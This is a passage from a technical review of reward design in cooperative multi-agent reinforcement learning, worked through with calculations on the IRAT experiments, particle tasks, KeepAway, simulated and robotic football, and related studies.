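Wang and colleagues also attribute the summed reward's poor result to negative individual rewards cancelling positive team rewards. Suppose a predator averages 0.8 units from the nearest prey for 25 steps. Its distance penalties total −20, so a joint catch worth 20 brings its overall reward to zero, not counting the 5 for the hit.

To test this explanation, they replaced the distance penalty with a reward that is always positive,

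$$\frac{1}{0.05 + d},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest prey. The five baselines that use the individual reward then all earned more team reward than before. IRAT did about equally well with either version. It never adds the two rewards together, so they have no chance to cancel.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of cancellation, however, because the new reward also has a different shape. When a predator moves from 0.5 units from the prey to 0.125, which is contact distance in OpenAI's code, the old penalty shrinks by 0.375 per step, while the new reward grows by about 3.9, ten times as much. Predators therefore have a much stronger incentive to close in at short range, where joint catches happen.

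The results for individual reward alone suggest that this matters. Predators trained only on that reward also did better with the positive version, and they had no team reward that could have cancelled it.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that cancellation does much harm by itself. A policy-gradient learner's updates depend on the difference between the return and the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts −20 and the predator ends with zero, the advantage is +20, the same as if the critic had predicted zero and the predator had ended with 20. The negative rewards could still add noise if the critic is poor. A cleaner test would be to add a constant, say 3, to the old penalty at every step. This would make nearly all the individual rewards positive while raising every policy's total over a 25-step episode by the same 75.

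### Spread: a penalty that appears after success

Four agents must find two landmarks. A landmark counts as discovered when at least two agents reach it together, and the first discovery gives the team a reward of 10. Each agent also receives a penalty based on its distance to the nearest undiscovered landmark. As with the two heavy boxes earlier, the penalty jumps when the agents discover the first landmark, because it then depends on their distance to the second.

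According to Wang and colleagues, this jump makes the agents stay where they are. Every baseline that learned anything stopped at one landmark, with a team reward of 10. IRAT's agents went further, and their individual reward fell late in training as their team reward rose.

A calculation that is not in Wang and colleagues' paper suggests that the summed reward still favored finding both landmarks. Suppose the landmarks are 1 unit apart, a discovered landmark stays discovered, and the second is also worth 10. The agents are at the first landmark with 15 steps left, and walking to the second takes 10 steps. The table shows what each agent would earn from then on.

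| Behavior | Team reward | Distance penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait beside the first landmark without triggering its discovery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discover the first and stay there | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Discover the first, then the second | 20 | −5 | 15 |

Finding both is clearly best, and stopping after one is worse than finding neither. Under individual reward alone, waiting without finding anything would be best, so in that case the penalty does change the objective.

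These totals make the outcome a little puzzling. Once the agents have discovered the first landmark, even a lone agent would gain by walking to the second, because its penalty would shrink with each step. Wang and colleagues' explanation accounts well for agents that avoid a first discovery, but less well for agents that stop after making one. The agents may have had too little experience of what happens after a discovery, since untrained agents seldom make one and an episode soon ends.

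### Attack: a penalty for what success requires

Three agents must reach one landmark at the same time. If they do, the team receives a reward of 20 and the episode ends. Each agent receives a penalty for its distance from the landmark and, by the usual convention, a penalty of 1 for each collision. Wang and colleagues say that the agents are bound to collide when they reach the landmark together, because each agent has a size of 0.1 and the landmark only 0.02.

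Whether three agents can attack the landmark together without colliding depends on what counts as reaching it. If an agent only has to touch the landmark, its center must come within 0.12 units of the landmark's center. Three agents can stand in a triangle without overlapping when their centers are 0.1155 units from the landmark's center. An attack without collisions is possible in this case, but the margin is less than 0.005 units, so learning agents will almost never manage it. If an agent's center has to be on the landmark, collisions are unavoidable.

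The baselines could have failed because the collision penalty changed the objective or created a trap during learning. Wang and colleagues don't say which. The estimate below was calculated separately, using their reward values. It assumes that each agent starts 1 unit from the landmark, takes 10 steps to get there and receives its own penalties plus the full team reward, without discounting.

| Behavior | Distance penalty | Collision penalty | Team reward | Total per agent |
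|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack after one step of contact with both teammates | −5 | −2 | 20 | 13 |
| Attack after five such steps | −5.5 | −10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Wait 0.15 units from the landmark until the end | −7 | 0 | 0 | −7 |

A successful attack earns far more reward than the alternatives. The agents would have to bump into both teammates for about ten steps before waiting became the better choice, or about four steps if each agent received all three agents' penalties but only one copy of the team reward. The summed reward therefore almost certainly kept the right objective, and the agents failed because learning got stuck on a worse policy.

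Agents can get stuck here much as they do in the heavy-box example. Suppose closing in on the landmark usually means three steps of contact with both teammates, for a total penalty of 6 per agent. The attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 30 per cent of the time. Early in training, attempts rarely succeed, so each agent learns to keep its distance, which makes the others' attempts even less likely to succeed. This would explain why Multi-Critic and PCGrad earned some team reward early on and then declined.

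With individual reward alone, agents don't receive the 20 points, so a quick attack earns −7, about the same as waiting, and further collisions lower the reward. The penalty therefore changes which behaviour is best, and agents that optimise individual reward well should attack less often. IRAT's agents earned less individual reward than agents trained on it alone because their successful attacks involved more collisions.

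The estimate assumes that the two rewards keep their original sizes. Wang and colleagues' learners rescale rewards during training, which could change the balance in Multi-Critic, where each reward has its own critic. The original code for OpenAI's Spread task also counts each agent as colliding with itself, a constant penalty of 1 per step. If Attack inherited that rule, attacking would be even more attractive, because ending the episode early would spare every agent the remaining penalties.

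If the problem is a trap, a lower weight on the individual reward should help. At a quarter of the weight, an agent would lose 1.5 instead of 6 by closing in, and would need to succeed only 7.5 per cent of the time for the attempt to be worthwhile. A designer could also introduce the collision penalty later. Farama's *Simple Spread*, the documentation for a related landmark task, describes an optional first stage in which agents train without the penalty until they have learned to cover landmarks, after which the designer restores it.

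### Walking robots and StarCraft

Wang and colleagues also tried tasks outside the particle environment. In Multiwalker, two bipedal robots carry a package as far to the right as they can. The team reward is dense because it tracks the package's progress, and it includes a penalty of 50 for failure. Each robot also receives an individual reward for staying upright and moving right, with a penalty of 5 for falling.

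Robots trained on the team reward made some progress, but those trained on individual reward did better. IRAT earned the most team reward, while the other baselines mostly failed to beat training on either reward alone. The robots already received frequent feedback, and the difficulty was controlling their legs. Individual rewards can evidently help even when the team reward isn't sparse, by making it easier for each robot to learn a skill it needs.

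In two StarCraft battles, the team earned a reward of 20 for winning. Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's usual dense reward as the individual reward. With three units against five, IRAT reached a 100 per cent win rate sooner than the other methods. With ten against eleven, it finished with a higher win rate. Because the benchmark gives its dense reward to the whole team, these battles test whether IRAT can learn from a proxy without optimizing it in place of the team reward, but not how to divide a reward among agents.

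### Limits of the comparison

Wang and colleagues designed the three particle tasks, their individual rewards and IRAT, the method that performed best. That is reasonable for showing how a method works, but it makes the size of IRAT's lead a poor predictor of how it would compare on other tasks. A designer with a new task seldom knows whether a reward is useful or misleading, and real rewards can be useful in some situations and misleading in others.

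They also adjusted IRAT to each task. For example, the penalty that pulls the individual policy toward the team policy ends up twice as strong in Spread as in Predator-Prey. They describe the summed-reward baseline as simply adding the two rewards. The Attack estimate suggests that the weighting in this sum could matter a great deal, so tuning it as carefully as IRAT might narrow the gap between the two methods.

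The particle teams had only three to five agents, so the experiments don't show how well the methods handle the noise that grows with team size. Training two policies and two critics per agent also takes little computation in a team of five. The code repository *ICML2022-IRAT* by MDrW includes scripts for the particle, Multiwalker and StarCraft tests and the settings used for the published results, so other researchers could repeat the tests with different weights and larger teams.

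### When each agent learns its own extra reward

In a more recent study on particle tasks, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) gave each agent a small network that learns an extra reward from that agent's own observations. Akella draws a much broader conclusion about individual rewards, that they can't overcome basic coordination problems when learned this way, and that tightly coordinated tasks need centralised training.

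The test uses the standard Spread task, which differs from Wang and colleagues' version. Three agents must cover three landmarks. At each step, the team's reward falls by the distance from each landmark to its closest agent, and agents lose 1 for a collision. Akella compared the learned rewards with MAPPO, which has a central critic, and with IPPO, which has only local critics. Akella trained each method for 5,000 episodes with three random seeds.

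| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.273 |
| IPPO | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.960 |
| Learned individual rewards | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.888 |

The comparison between the bottom two rows is more informative, and it shows no detectable difference from the learned rewards. Akella describes training the reward network jointly with the policy but, unlike LIIR, describes no separate step that checks the learned reward against the team's results. The result is therefore weak evidence against learned rewards in general.

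The 26-point gap between MAPPO and the learned rewards is hard to interpret. The task's own reward consists only of penalties, so it can never be positive, and MAPPO's 1.92 must include bonuses. Akella added a bonus of 0.5 for each covered landmark and another for being close to a landmark. But according to Akella, all three methods received these bonuses, and MAPPO covered the fewest landmarks.

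Akella calls this a coordination paradox and suggests that MAPPO's agents found positions that reduced the total distance without covering landmarks. This is possible in principle, because OpenAI's code counts a landmark as covered only when an agent is within 0.1 units. Three agents that each stop 0.11 units from a different landmark cover none and lose only 0.33 per step. A team with one agent on a landmark and the other two landmarks 1 unit from the nearest agent covers one but loses 2. But such positions still can't produce a positive score, so the published figures don't show how well MAPPO's agents did on the task.

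None of the teams covered even one landmark on average, which suggests that they needed more training. They trained for 5,000 episodes of 25 steps, or 125,000 steps in total. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained for 8 million steps on Spread, 64 times as many. MAPPO also had a higher learning rate and made more passes over each batch of data than the other two methods in Akella's study, so the critic wasn't the only difference.

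### The proof sketch

Akella also sketches a proof that even the best individual rewards need not lead agents to the best team outcome. His argument is that if an extra reward depends only on an agent's own situation and action, its gradient can't reflect how agents affect one another. But each agent in the study also trains on the environment's reward, which depends on all the agents, and the gradient in the sketch omits that reward.

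An extra reward of zero is enough to show the problem. It depends on nothing outside the agent, and each agent still maximises the team reward, so the best joint policy is always an equilibrium. Agents may still settle on a worse equilibrium, as in the climbing game, but so can MAPPO's agents.

Akella also argues that the learned rewards fail because agents don't have access to their teammates' positions, but in this task each agent observes their relative positions. Farama describes the task as generally solvable even when agents see only some of their neighbors, because an agent can learn to cover landmarks greedily without global information.

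*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that decentralised policies get the same expected updates from a central critic as from decentralised critics. A central critic can therefore train them without bias, but it can't solve the cooperation problems of decentralised learners. The paper also shows that a critic can introduce unbounded bias if its input is only the state and not the agents' histories.

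### Central and local critics in other tests

Amato reports that MAPPO and IPPO typically perform similarly on standard benchmarks. The table shows average returns from *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment*, where values closer to zero are better. The paper introduces MACA, a method that estimates credit for single agents and for groups.

| Task | MAPPO | IPPO | COMA | MACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
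| Spread | −67.96 | −67.01 | −109.09 | −61.95 |
| Reference | −12.19 | −29.63 | −39.71 | −12.04 |
| Speaker Listener | −9.10 | −9.41 | −31.80 | −9.17 |

MAPPO and IPPO perform almost equally on Spread, the task Akella used. They differ much more on Reference, where each agent knows only its partner's destination and has to communicate it. Even on that task, Yu and colleagues found IPPO only slightly behind MAPPO over ten seeds, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the implementation as well as the task.

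Better credit assignment brought a modest gain on Spread, from −67.96 to −61.95. COMA, which learns an estimate of each agent's credit, did far worse than giving every agent the shared reward, so, as in the wildfire experiment, a learned estimate can be less useful than no estimate.

These returns aren't directly comparable with Akella's, because papers define the reward differently. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025), for instance, squares each landmark's distance to the closest agent. An agent that stops 0.1 units from a landmark then loses only 0.01, so good coverage and perfect coverage receive nearly the same reward.

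### Individual rewards for exploring and for being different

Some methods generate individual rewards without a designer's knowledge of the task. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes two that encourage agents to behave differently from one another, which seems useful for covering separate landmarks. EOI rewards an agent when a classifier can identify it from its observations. CDS rewards agents for following distinguishable paths while letting them share most of their network. The table gives average returns on Spread, where values closer to zero are again better.

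| Method | 4 agents | 5 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | −971 | −1,910 | −5,926 |
| CDS | −809 | −1,642 | −6,251 |
| EOI | −1,963 | −5,817 | −13,211 |

CDS beat MAPPO with four and five agents and fell slightly behind with eight, while EOI did much worse at every size. The methods use different underlying learners, so the extra reward may not explain the whole difference. But an agent can be easy to tell apart from its teammates without being near a landmark. A reward for being distinguishable is therefore another proxy, and EOI's agents seem to have pursued it too far.

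Standard Spread gives the team feedback at every step, so an extra reward has less room to help. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* tests exploration rewards where feedback is sparse. In one rover task, ten agents had to observe two distant sites, with five agents needed at each, and the team reward came only at the end of an episode. Agents rewarded for exploring in ways that complemented their teammates covered the area with more coordination than agents whose exploration reward depended only on their own observations. Agents given a mixture of the two rewards explored less thoroughly than those given only the complementary reward, but reached the maximum team reward sooner.

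## What the football experiments show

Football is a harder test of individual rewards than the particle tasks, because a goal can depend on hundreds of earlier actions by several players. The vibrating robot described earlier was also playing football, and a reward for touching the ball misled it. If each touch earned 0.01, a goal earned 1, and the robot touched the ball five times a second, it would earn as much as a goal every 20 seconds.

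A potential-based reward would remove this incentive. Suppose the potential is 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the robot gains 1 when it makes contact and loses 1 when it pulls away, so vibrating earns no net reward.

### Rewarding the robot nearest the ball

*Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997) compared a shared reward with an individual one in simulated robot soccer. Each team had four robots. Each robot's only input was whether it was behind the ball, meaning between the ball and its own goal. In each of these two situations, it chose one of three skills: move to the ball, get behind the ball, or move to the back of the field. There were therefore nine possible policies, and each robot used Q-learning to learn one of them.

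The opponents used the same skills but followed a fixed plan with three forwards and a goalie. Under the shared reward, every learning robot received +1 when its team scored and −1 when the opponents did. Under the individual reward, only the robot nearest the ball when a goal was scored received the +1 or −1. Balch ran ten trials of 100 games with each reward, and each game lasted ten goals.

| | Shared reward | Reward to the nearest robot only |
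|---|---|---|
| Average score | Won 6–4 | Lost 4–6 |
| Policy changes per game after 100 games | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Roles learned | One forward, with the others split between goalie and a midfield role | Four forwards |

The averages include the games at the start of training. The individual reward produced stable policies sooner, as expected from a reward that depends mostly on a robot's own actions. But all ten teams trained on it ended up with four robots chasing the ball and none defending.

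Except in ties, exactly one robot is nearest the ball when a goal goes in, so the individual rewards add up to the shared reward. The team lost because the wrong robot received the reward, as in the Overcooked kitchen where the supplier stopped passing onions. The choice of event to reward and the size of the reward were both sound.

For example, suppose the opponents will score half the time if the goalie keeps away and a fifth of the time if it comes out to block. Blocking raises the team's expected reward by 0.3. But it lowers the goalie's own expected reward from 0 to −0.2, because the goalie, rather than a teammate, is then the robot nearest the ball when a goal goes in. A difference reward would have given the goalie +0.3 for coming out.

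The shared reward worked well here partly because the problem was small. Four robots with nine policies each can form only 6,561 teams, and Balch's robots could find a good one despite the noise from their teammates' actions. They still hadn't fully settled after 100 games, usually because one robot kept switching between the goalie and midfield roles.

### Takers that spread out or divide the work

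In KeepAway, a smaller game, the keepers try to hold on to the ball while the takers, who have one player fewer, try to take it from them. *Effects of Shaping a Reward on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons why a reward for keepers is hard to design. The game has no explicit goal, so it isn't obvious when to give a reward. It is also difficult to divide the reward fairly among players who contributed in different ways.

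Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, trained the takers instead. Each taker repeatedly chose between tackling the keeper with the ball and marking one of the other keepers. Even without shaping, two takers facing three keepers on a 20-by-20-metre pitch won the ball in an average of 4.8 seconds, faster than takers trained in earlier studies.

The researchers then added potential-based rewards of three kinds:

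- **Separation** encouraged all the takers to spread out.
- **Roles** encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark.
- **Combined** shaping did both.

The form of the reward for separation matters. A bonus for every second that the takers stand far apart would encourage them to stay apart and let the keepers keep the ball. If the potential is instead the distance between two takers, they gain 4 when they move from 10 metres apart to 14, lose 4 when they return to 10, and gain nothing by standing still.

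The role scheme addresses a coordination problem. If both takers tackle, the keeper has a free teammate to pass to, and if both mark, nobody puts pressure on the ball. Either taker could do the tackling, so the pair has at least two good arrangements and can waste time switching between them. The researchers encouraged one taker to tackle by assigning potentials to state-action pairs, which made one arrangement more likely from the start. A taker could still abandon its role when the situation required a different action.

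On a larger, 50-by-50-metre pitch, takers trained with reward shaping settled on a stable joint policy sooner than those trained without it, with two takers against three keepers and with three against four. In the three-against-four game, they also won the ball faster at the end of training. Devlin and colleagues averaged each curve over at least 25 runs and report similar benefits with up to four takers against five keepers.

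The improvement in final performance is consistent with the guarantee for potential-based shaping, which does not determine which equilibrium a team reaches. Devlin and colleagues note that a misleading scheme could just as easily have made final performance worse. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, which covers two KeepAway problems, likewise found that shaping can shorten learning and change the team's final performance.

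The takers' basic reward already penalised them for every moment the keepers held the ball, so they didn't need shaping to reach a first success, as they would have if only goals were rewarded. Shaping mainly gave them guidance on how to work together.

### Payment for moving the ball forward

In Kurach and colleagues' original tests of Google Research Football, one learner controlled whichever player was active. The simulator's checkpoint reward gives a team 0.1 for each of ten regions it reaches with the ball. This reward greatly sped up learning with the two policy-gradient algorithms they tried, but made little difference to a third algorithm that learned the values of actions.

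A team can collect each of these rewards only once per match, so it can't earn more by moving back and forth. A team that scores also receives any it has not yet collected, so it loses nothing by scoring from a distance.

The checkpoint reward can still change the best tactics. Suppose a long ball is certain to reach a new region but raises the chance of conceding a goal by 5 percentage points, without improving the team's chance of scoring. Playing it lowers the expected task reward by 0.05 but earns a checkpoint reward of 0.1, so the combined reward favors a pass that the task reward alone would discourage.

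Without discounting, the checkpoint reward would be potential-based if the team had to give back its checkpoint points at the final whistle, with a potential of 0.1 for each checkpoint reached so far. Because the team keeps these points, it earns 1 point for a goalless draw in which it reaches ten checkpoints. A one-goal win with no checkpoints reached would earn the same if scoring didn't also award the missing checkpoint points.

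The exact rule also depends on how the program records possession. In a mailing-list discussion, *What are possible rewards when checkpoints are enabled?*, the developers acknowledged a case where a team misses a checkpoint reward because the program doesn't record the player as having the ball just before or just after. They were inclined not to fix this, because that would mean releasing a new version of the simulator and rerunning all their experiments.

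### Four attackers and a weak defence

Wang and colleagues tested individual rewards much more directly in the same simulator. Their learners controlled the four outfield players of a five-a-side team. The simulator's built-in rules controlled both goalkeepers and the four outfield opponents, whose difficulty was set to 0.05 out of a maximum of 1.

Play took place only in the attacking half. On a scale from 0 at the halfway line to 1 at the opponents' goal line, the attackers started at random positions between 0.51 and 0.65 and the defenders between 0.66 and 0.8. One attacker started with the ball. An episode ended when the team scored, when the ball went back over the halfway line, or after 3,000 steps.

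The team reward was 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. The individual rewards were more complicated.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A player runs off the playing area | −0.02 |
| A player goes beyond the offside line | −0.04 |
| A player is still in an offside position | −0.01 |
| Shot from a central position with $x$ above 0.66 | +0.16 |
| Shot with $x$ below 0.3 | −0.08 |
| Completed pass | +0.4 |
| Pass that loses the ball | −0.4 |
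| Offside pass | −0.2 |
| A player takes the ball back over the halfway line | −0.3 |
| The player with the ball loses it | −0.03 |
| A player wins the ball back | +0.03 |

Wang and colleagues trained each method for 50 million steps with four random seeds. Every 500,000 steps, they measured the average number of goals in 50 games of 3,000 steps each. All the methods used MAPPO as the underlying learner.

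Players trained on individual reward alone scored far more goals early on than those trained on team reward alone, but their scoring began to fall after about 15 million steps. Players trained on the sum of the two rewards also improved quickly and kept improving, but they finished below those trained on team reward alone. Multi-Critic, which uses a separate critic for each reward but adds the results, followed the same pattern as the summed reward.

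IRAT, which trains separate policies on individual and team rewards, learned fastest. It averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million. But players trained on team reward alone caught up near the end of training. In this task, individual rewards made learning much faster but did not produce a better final team.

Team reward alone failed in all three particle tasks but succeeded in football, partly because a player with the ball starts just outside the area where shots earn a reward, and the defenders are weak. Even unskilled players will sometimes score, and a few goals are enough for the critic to start learning which positions are promising.

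The same fact may explain why switching from individual to team reward partway through training worked better in football than in Predator-Prey. After the switch, the Predator-Prey agents gradually forgot how to hunt, while the football players, who switched after 20 million steps, scored more. The players were already scoring regularly by then, so the team reward could keep reinforcing their skills.

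### Why three passes don't simply outweigh a goal

Wang and colleagues counted passes during the evaluation games and found that no method produced a team that preferred passing. In recordings of the trained teams, players dribbled into the penalty area and shot. Excessive passing therefore doesn't seem to explain the summed reward's weaker finish, although the rewards in the table could encourage it. A completed pass earns 0.4, so three passes earn 1.2, more than the 1 for a goal.

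All four players receive the team reward of 1 for a goal, but an individual reward goes to only one player. If that player is the passer, three passes by three different players give each of them only 0.4, less than each would receive for a goal.

Discounting weakens the incentive further. Suppose the four players pass in rotation, once every 20 steps, and never lose the ball. The player who has the ball now earns 0.4 immediately and again every 80 steps. With the discount factor of 0.993 that Wang and colleagues used, an endless series of these payments is worth

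$$\frac{0.4}{1 - 0.993^{80}} \approx 0.93.$$

A guaranteed goal is worth 1.16 to the same player, including 0.16 for the shot, so the summed reward favors scoring even when every pass succeeds. Passing would be worth more than a guaranteed goal only if the players passed more often than about once every 15 steps, though less frequent passing could still be worth more than a shot that might miss.

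Players trained on individual reward alone earn nothing for a goal beyond the reward for the shot. Perfect passing would then be worth 0.93 and a scoring shot 0.16, but these players didn't learn to prefer passing either.

One likely reason is the penalty for a failed pass. If half of a player's passes fail, the rewards and penalties cancel, and if more than half fail, passing loses points on average. Losing the ball while dribbling subtracts only 0.03. Players still learning to pass will fail at many passes, so a reward meant to encourage passing may have discouraged it at first.

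A pass also needs a teammate in a good position to receive it. The individual rewards penalize that teammate for going offside but don't directly reward it for getting open, unless the receiver shares the 0.4 reward. Rewarding only the passer could therefore fail to train the receiver, much as rewarding only the cook failed to train the supplier in Overcooked.

But these faults can't be the whole explanation, because players trained on team reward alone received neither the reward nor the penalty for passing, and they didn't learn to rely on passes. As Wang and colleagues conclude, dribbling was enough to beat these opponents. It is also much easier to learn than passing.

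### What the counts leave open

The number of passes rules out excessive passing as the cause of the summed reward's weaker final performance and of the late decline under individual reward alone, but it doesn't identify what did cause them. Wang and colleagues say only that the players trained on individual reward found a better way to collect that reward.

The shot counts give little support to one possible explanation, repeated shooting. A goal ends the training episode and, with it, a player's chance to earn more individual reward. A player trained on individual reward alone should therefore prefer a saved shot to a goal, provided the team can win the ball back and shoot again. A team that had learned this would take many shots and score few goals, but IRAT's players took the most shots throughout training.

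A player would gain nothing overall by repeatedly losing the ball and winning it back, because the penalty for losing it and the reward for winning it are both 0.03. IRAT's players made the most tackles.

The players could instead have become too cautious. If the penalty for remaining offside applies at every step, as its wording suggests, a forward who stays offside for 100 steps loses 1 point, as much as a goal is worth. Players could avoid such losses by staying further back, but they would miss some attacks. The published counts don't include time spent offside, which is needed to test this idea. Plotting each individual reward separately, before and after the decline began, would show where the extra points came from.

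Wang and colleagues interpret the high numbers of shots and tackles as evidence that IRAT's players learned better skills. However, the shots are partly a result of scoring. With six goals in a 3,000-step game, play must restart after each one, and if evaluation games follow the training rules, the learners get the ball back each time. A team that scores often therefore gets more attacks and more chances to shoot. Shots per attack, or the share of shots that go in, would measure skill better.

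### Letting match results set the weights

A designer who isn't sure how much reward to give for a pass or a run toward the ball can use population-based training to adjust the amounts based on the players' results. This method trains many players or teams at once, each with its own settings, including the weights on the extra rewards. From time to time, the program replaces a poor performer with a copy of a better one and slightly changes the copy's settings.

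Suppose one team gives a weight of 0.5 to running toward the ball and another gives it 0.1. If the second team wins more often, the program copies the second team's networks and weight into the first team, then may change the copied weight to 0.08 or 0.12. Each team still trains on a summed reward, but weights that produce ball-chasing instead of wins tend to disappear.

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu et al., 2019) used this approach for two-a-side football with simulated physics. The players progressed from random movement to chasing the ball and then to some cooperation. The extra rewards didn't themselves encourage cooperation, whereas in KeepAway the designers told the takers to spread out or divide the work.

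A later project, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), extended this work to humanoid players that also had to learn to run, turn and kick. It used drills for separate skills, and it distinguished the rewards that guide training from the measure that decides how good a player is. In the dribbling drill, that measure depends only on how close the ball is to a moving target:

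$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert x_{\text{ball}} - x_{\text{target}} \rVert}.$$

The player also receives rewards for moving toward the ball and for moving the ball toward the target. A player that runs to the ball without ever controlling it can earn the first reward, but it will do badly on the measure used to choose which players survive.

The measure for the kicking drill has the same form, with 1/5 in place of 1/2, so it falls more slowly with distance. When the ball is 10 units from the target, the dribbling version gives 0.007 and the kicking version gives 0.135. A long kick that ends somewhat closer to the target therefore noticeably changes a player's score under the kicking version but would barely change it under the dribbling version.

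In the shooting drill, the measure used for selection includes the ball's speed toward the goal, which is a proxy for scoring because a hard shot can still miss. Selection corrects the weights only to the extent that the chosen measure is right. In a full match, selection can use the result, which is closer to how MERL selects whole teams by team reward.

Like MERL, population-based training has no basis for ranking candidates until some team scores. It also needs far more computation than training one team, because players must be trained on each candidate set of weights.

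### Recent humanoid robots

Designers of physical football robots still rely on restricted extra rewards. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) trains a robot to find the ball, walk up to it and kick it toward the goal. One reward multiplies the ball's speed by the part of its velocity that points toward the goal, so for a straight kick, doubling the speed quadruples the reward. The designers cap this reward at 6 so that the robot can't exploit it by making the ball move too fast.

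If the formula has no other scaling, a straight kick at 2 metres a second earns 4, and one at 3 metres a second would earn 9 without the cap. With the cap, the robot still gets the early guidance but gains nothing from this reward by kicking faster than about 2.4 metres a second.

*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026), from November 2026, deals with rewards that conflict. Kicking requires the robot to speed the ball up, while trapping requires it to slow the ball down. A robot that always received both rewards would have reasons to do each badly. The reward at each step is therefore

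$$r_t = r_t^{\text{shared}} + \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}\{c_t = c\}\, r_t^{c},$$

where $c_t$ is the skill in use, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{c_t = c\}$ is 1 for that skill and 0 for the rest. When the robot is trapping the ball, only the trapping reward and the shared reward count.

The same design rewards standing still only when the commanded speed is below 0.05. This reward has a weight of 2, twice that of the rewards for facing the ball properly while kicking or trapping, so without the restriction a robot could earn a lot by never moving.

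Each of these projects trains one robot's skills, so neither needs a way to decide which teammate deserves a reward. But they show that, instead of lowering a reward's weight everywhere, designers can limit how much of it a robot can receive or turn it off when it conflicts with what the robot should be doing.

Rewarding goals can also cause problems, depending on what the designer wants. In 2025, Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara studied players meant to behave like human footballers. They observed that trained players tend to crowd around the ball or shoot too early, and partly blamed reward functions that always give large rewards for certain actions, including scoring. If the aim is realistic play, scoring is only a proxy for it. For a team that only has to win, an early shot is a mistake only if waiting would have given a better chance.

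### Opponents that dribbling can't beat

The keepers in KeepAway, the defenders in Wang and colleagues' task and Balch's opponents all followed fixed rules. Fixed opponents make comparisons between rewards fairer, because every method faces the same difficulty. But a team can also succeed against them with one tactic that a better opponent would soon stop.

Suppose an attacker must get past two defenders and beats each 80 per cent of the time. Dribbling past both then succeeds 64 per cent of the time. If a pass around them succeeds 60 per cent of the time, dribbling is slightly better, and a reward for passing can only distract the team. Against defenders whom the attacker beats 40 per cent of the time, dribbling succeeds only 16 per cent of the time, so passing is much better even if its success rate drops to 40 per cent.

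Wang and colleagues' pass reward might therefore become useful against stronger defenders. It might also remain harmful, because at a 40 per cent success rate a pass loses a player 0.08 points on average. The players would then have to learn from the team reward that passing leads to more goals despite its negative individual reward. This would test IRAT's main purpose much better than a task where nobody needs to pass.

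Stronger opponents would also make early goals rarer. Players trained on team reward alone caught up with IRAT here after nearly 50 million steps, but only because untrained players could score sometimes. If untrained players almost never scored, those given only the team reward might never start learning. IRAT's advantage could then become permanent, or IRAT could also fail if the individual rewards didn't lead to enough goals.

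The half-pitch also removes the problem that defeated Balch's teams. Wang and colleagues' learners can't concede a goal, because the episode ends when the ball returns to their own half, and the simulator controls their goalkeeper. Four forwards who all chase the ball would lose a full match if nobody defended, but this task requires no defending. A test on a full pitch, with a penalty for conceding, would show whether individual rewards for passes, shots and tackles leave any player with a reason to stay back.
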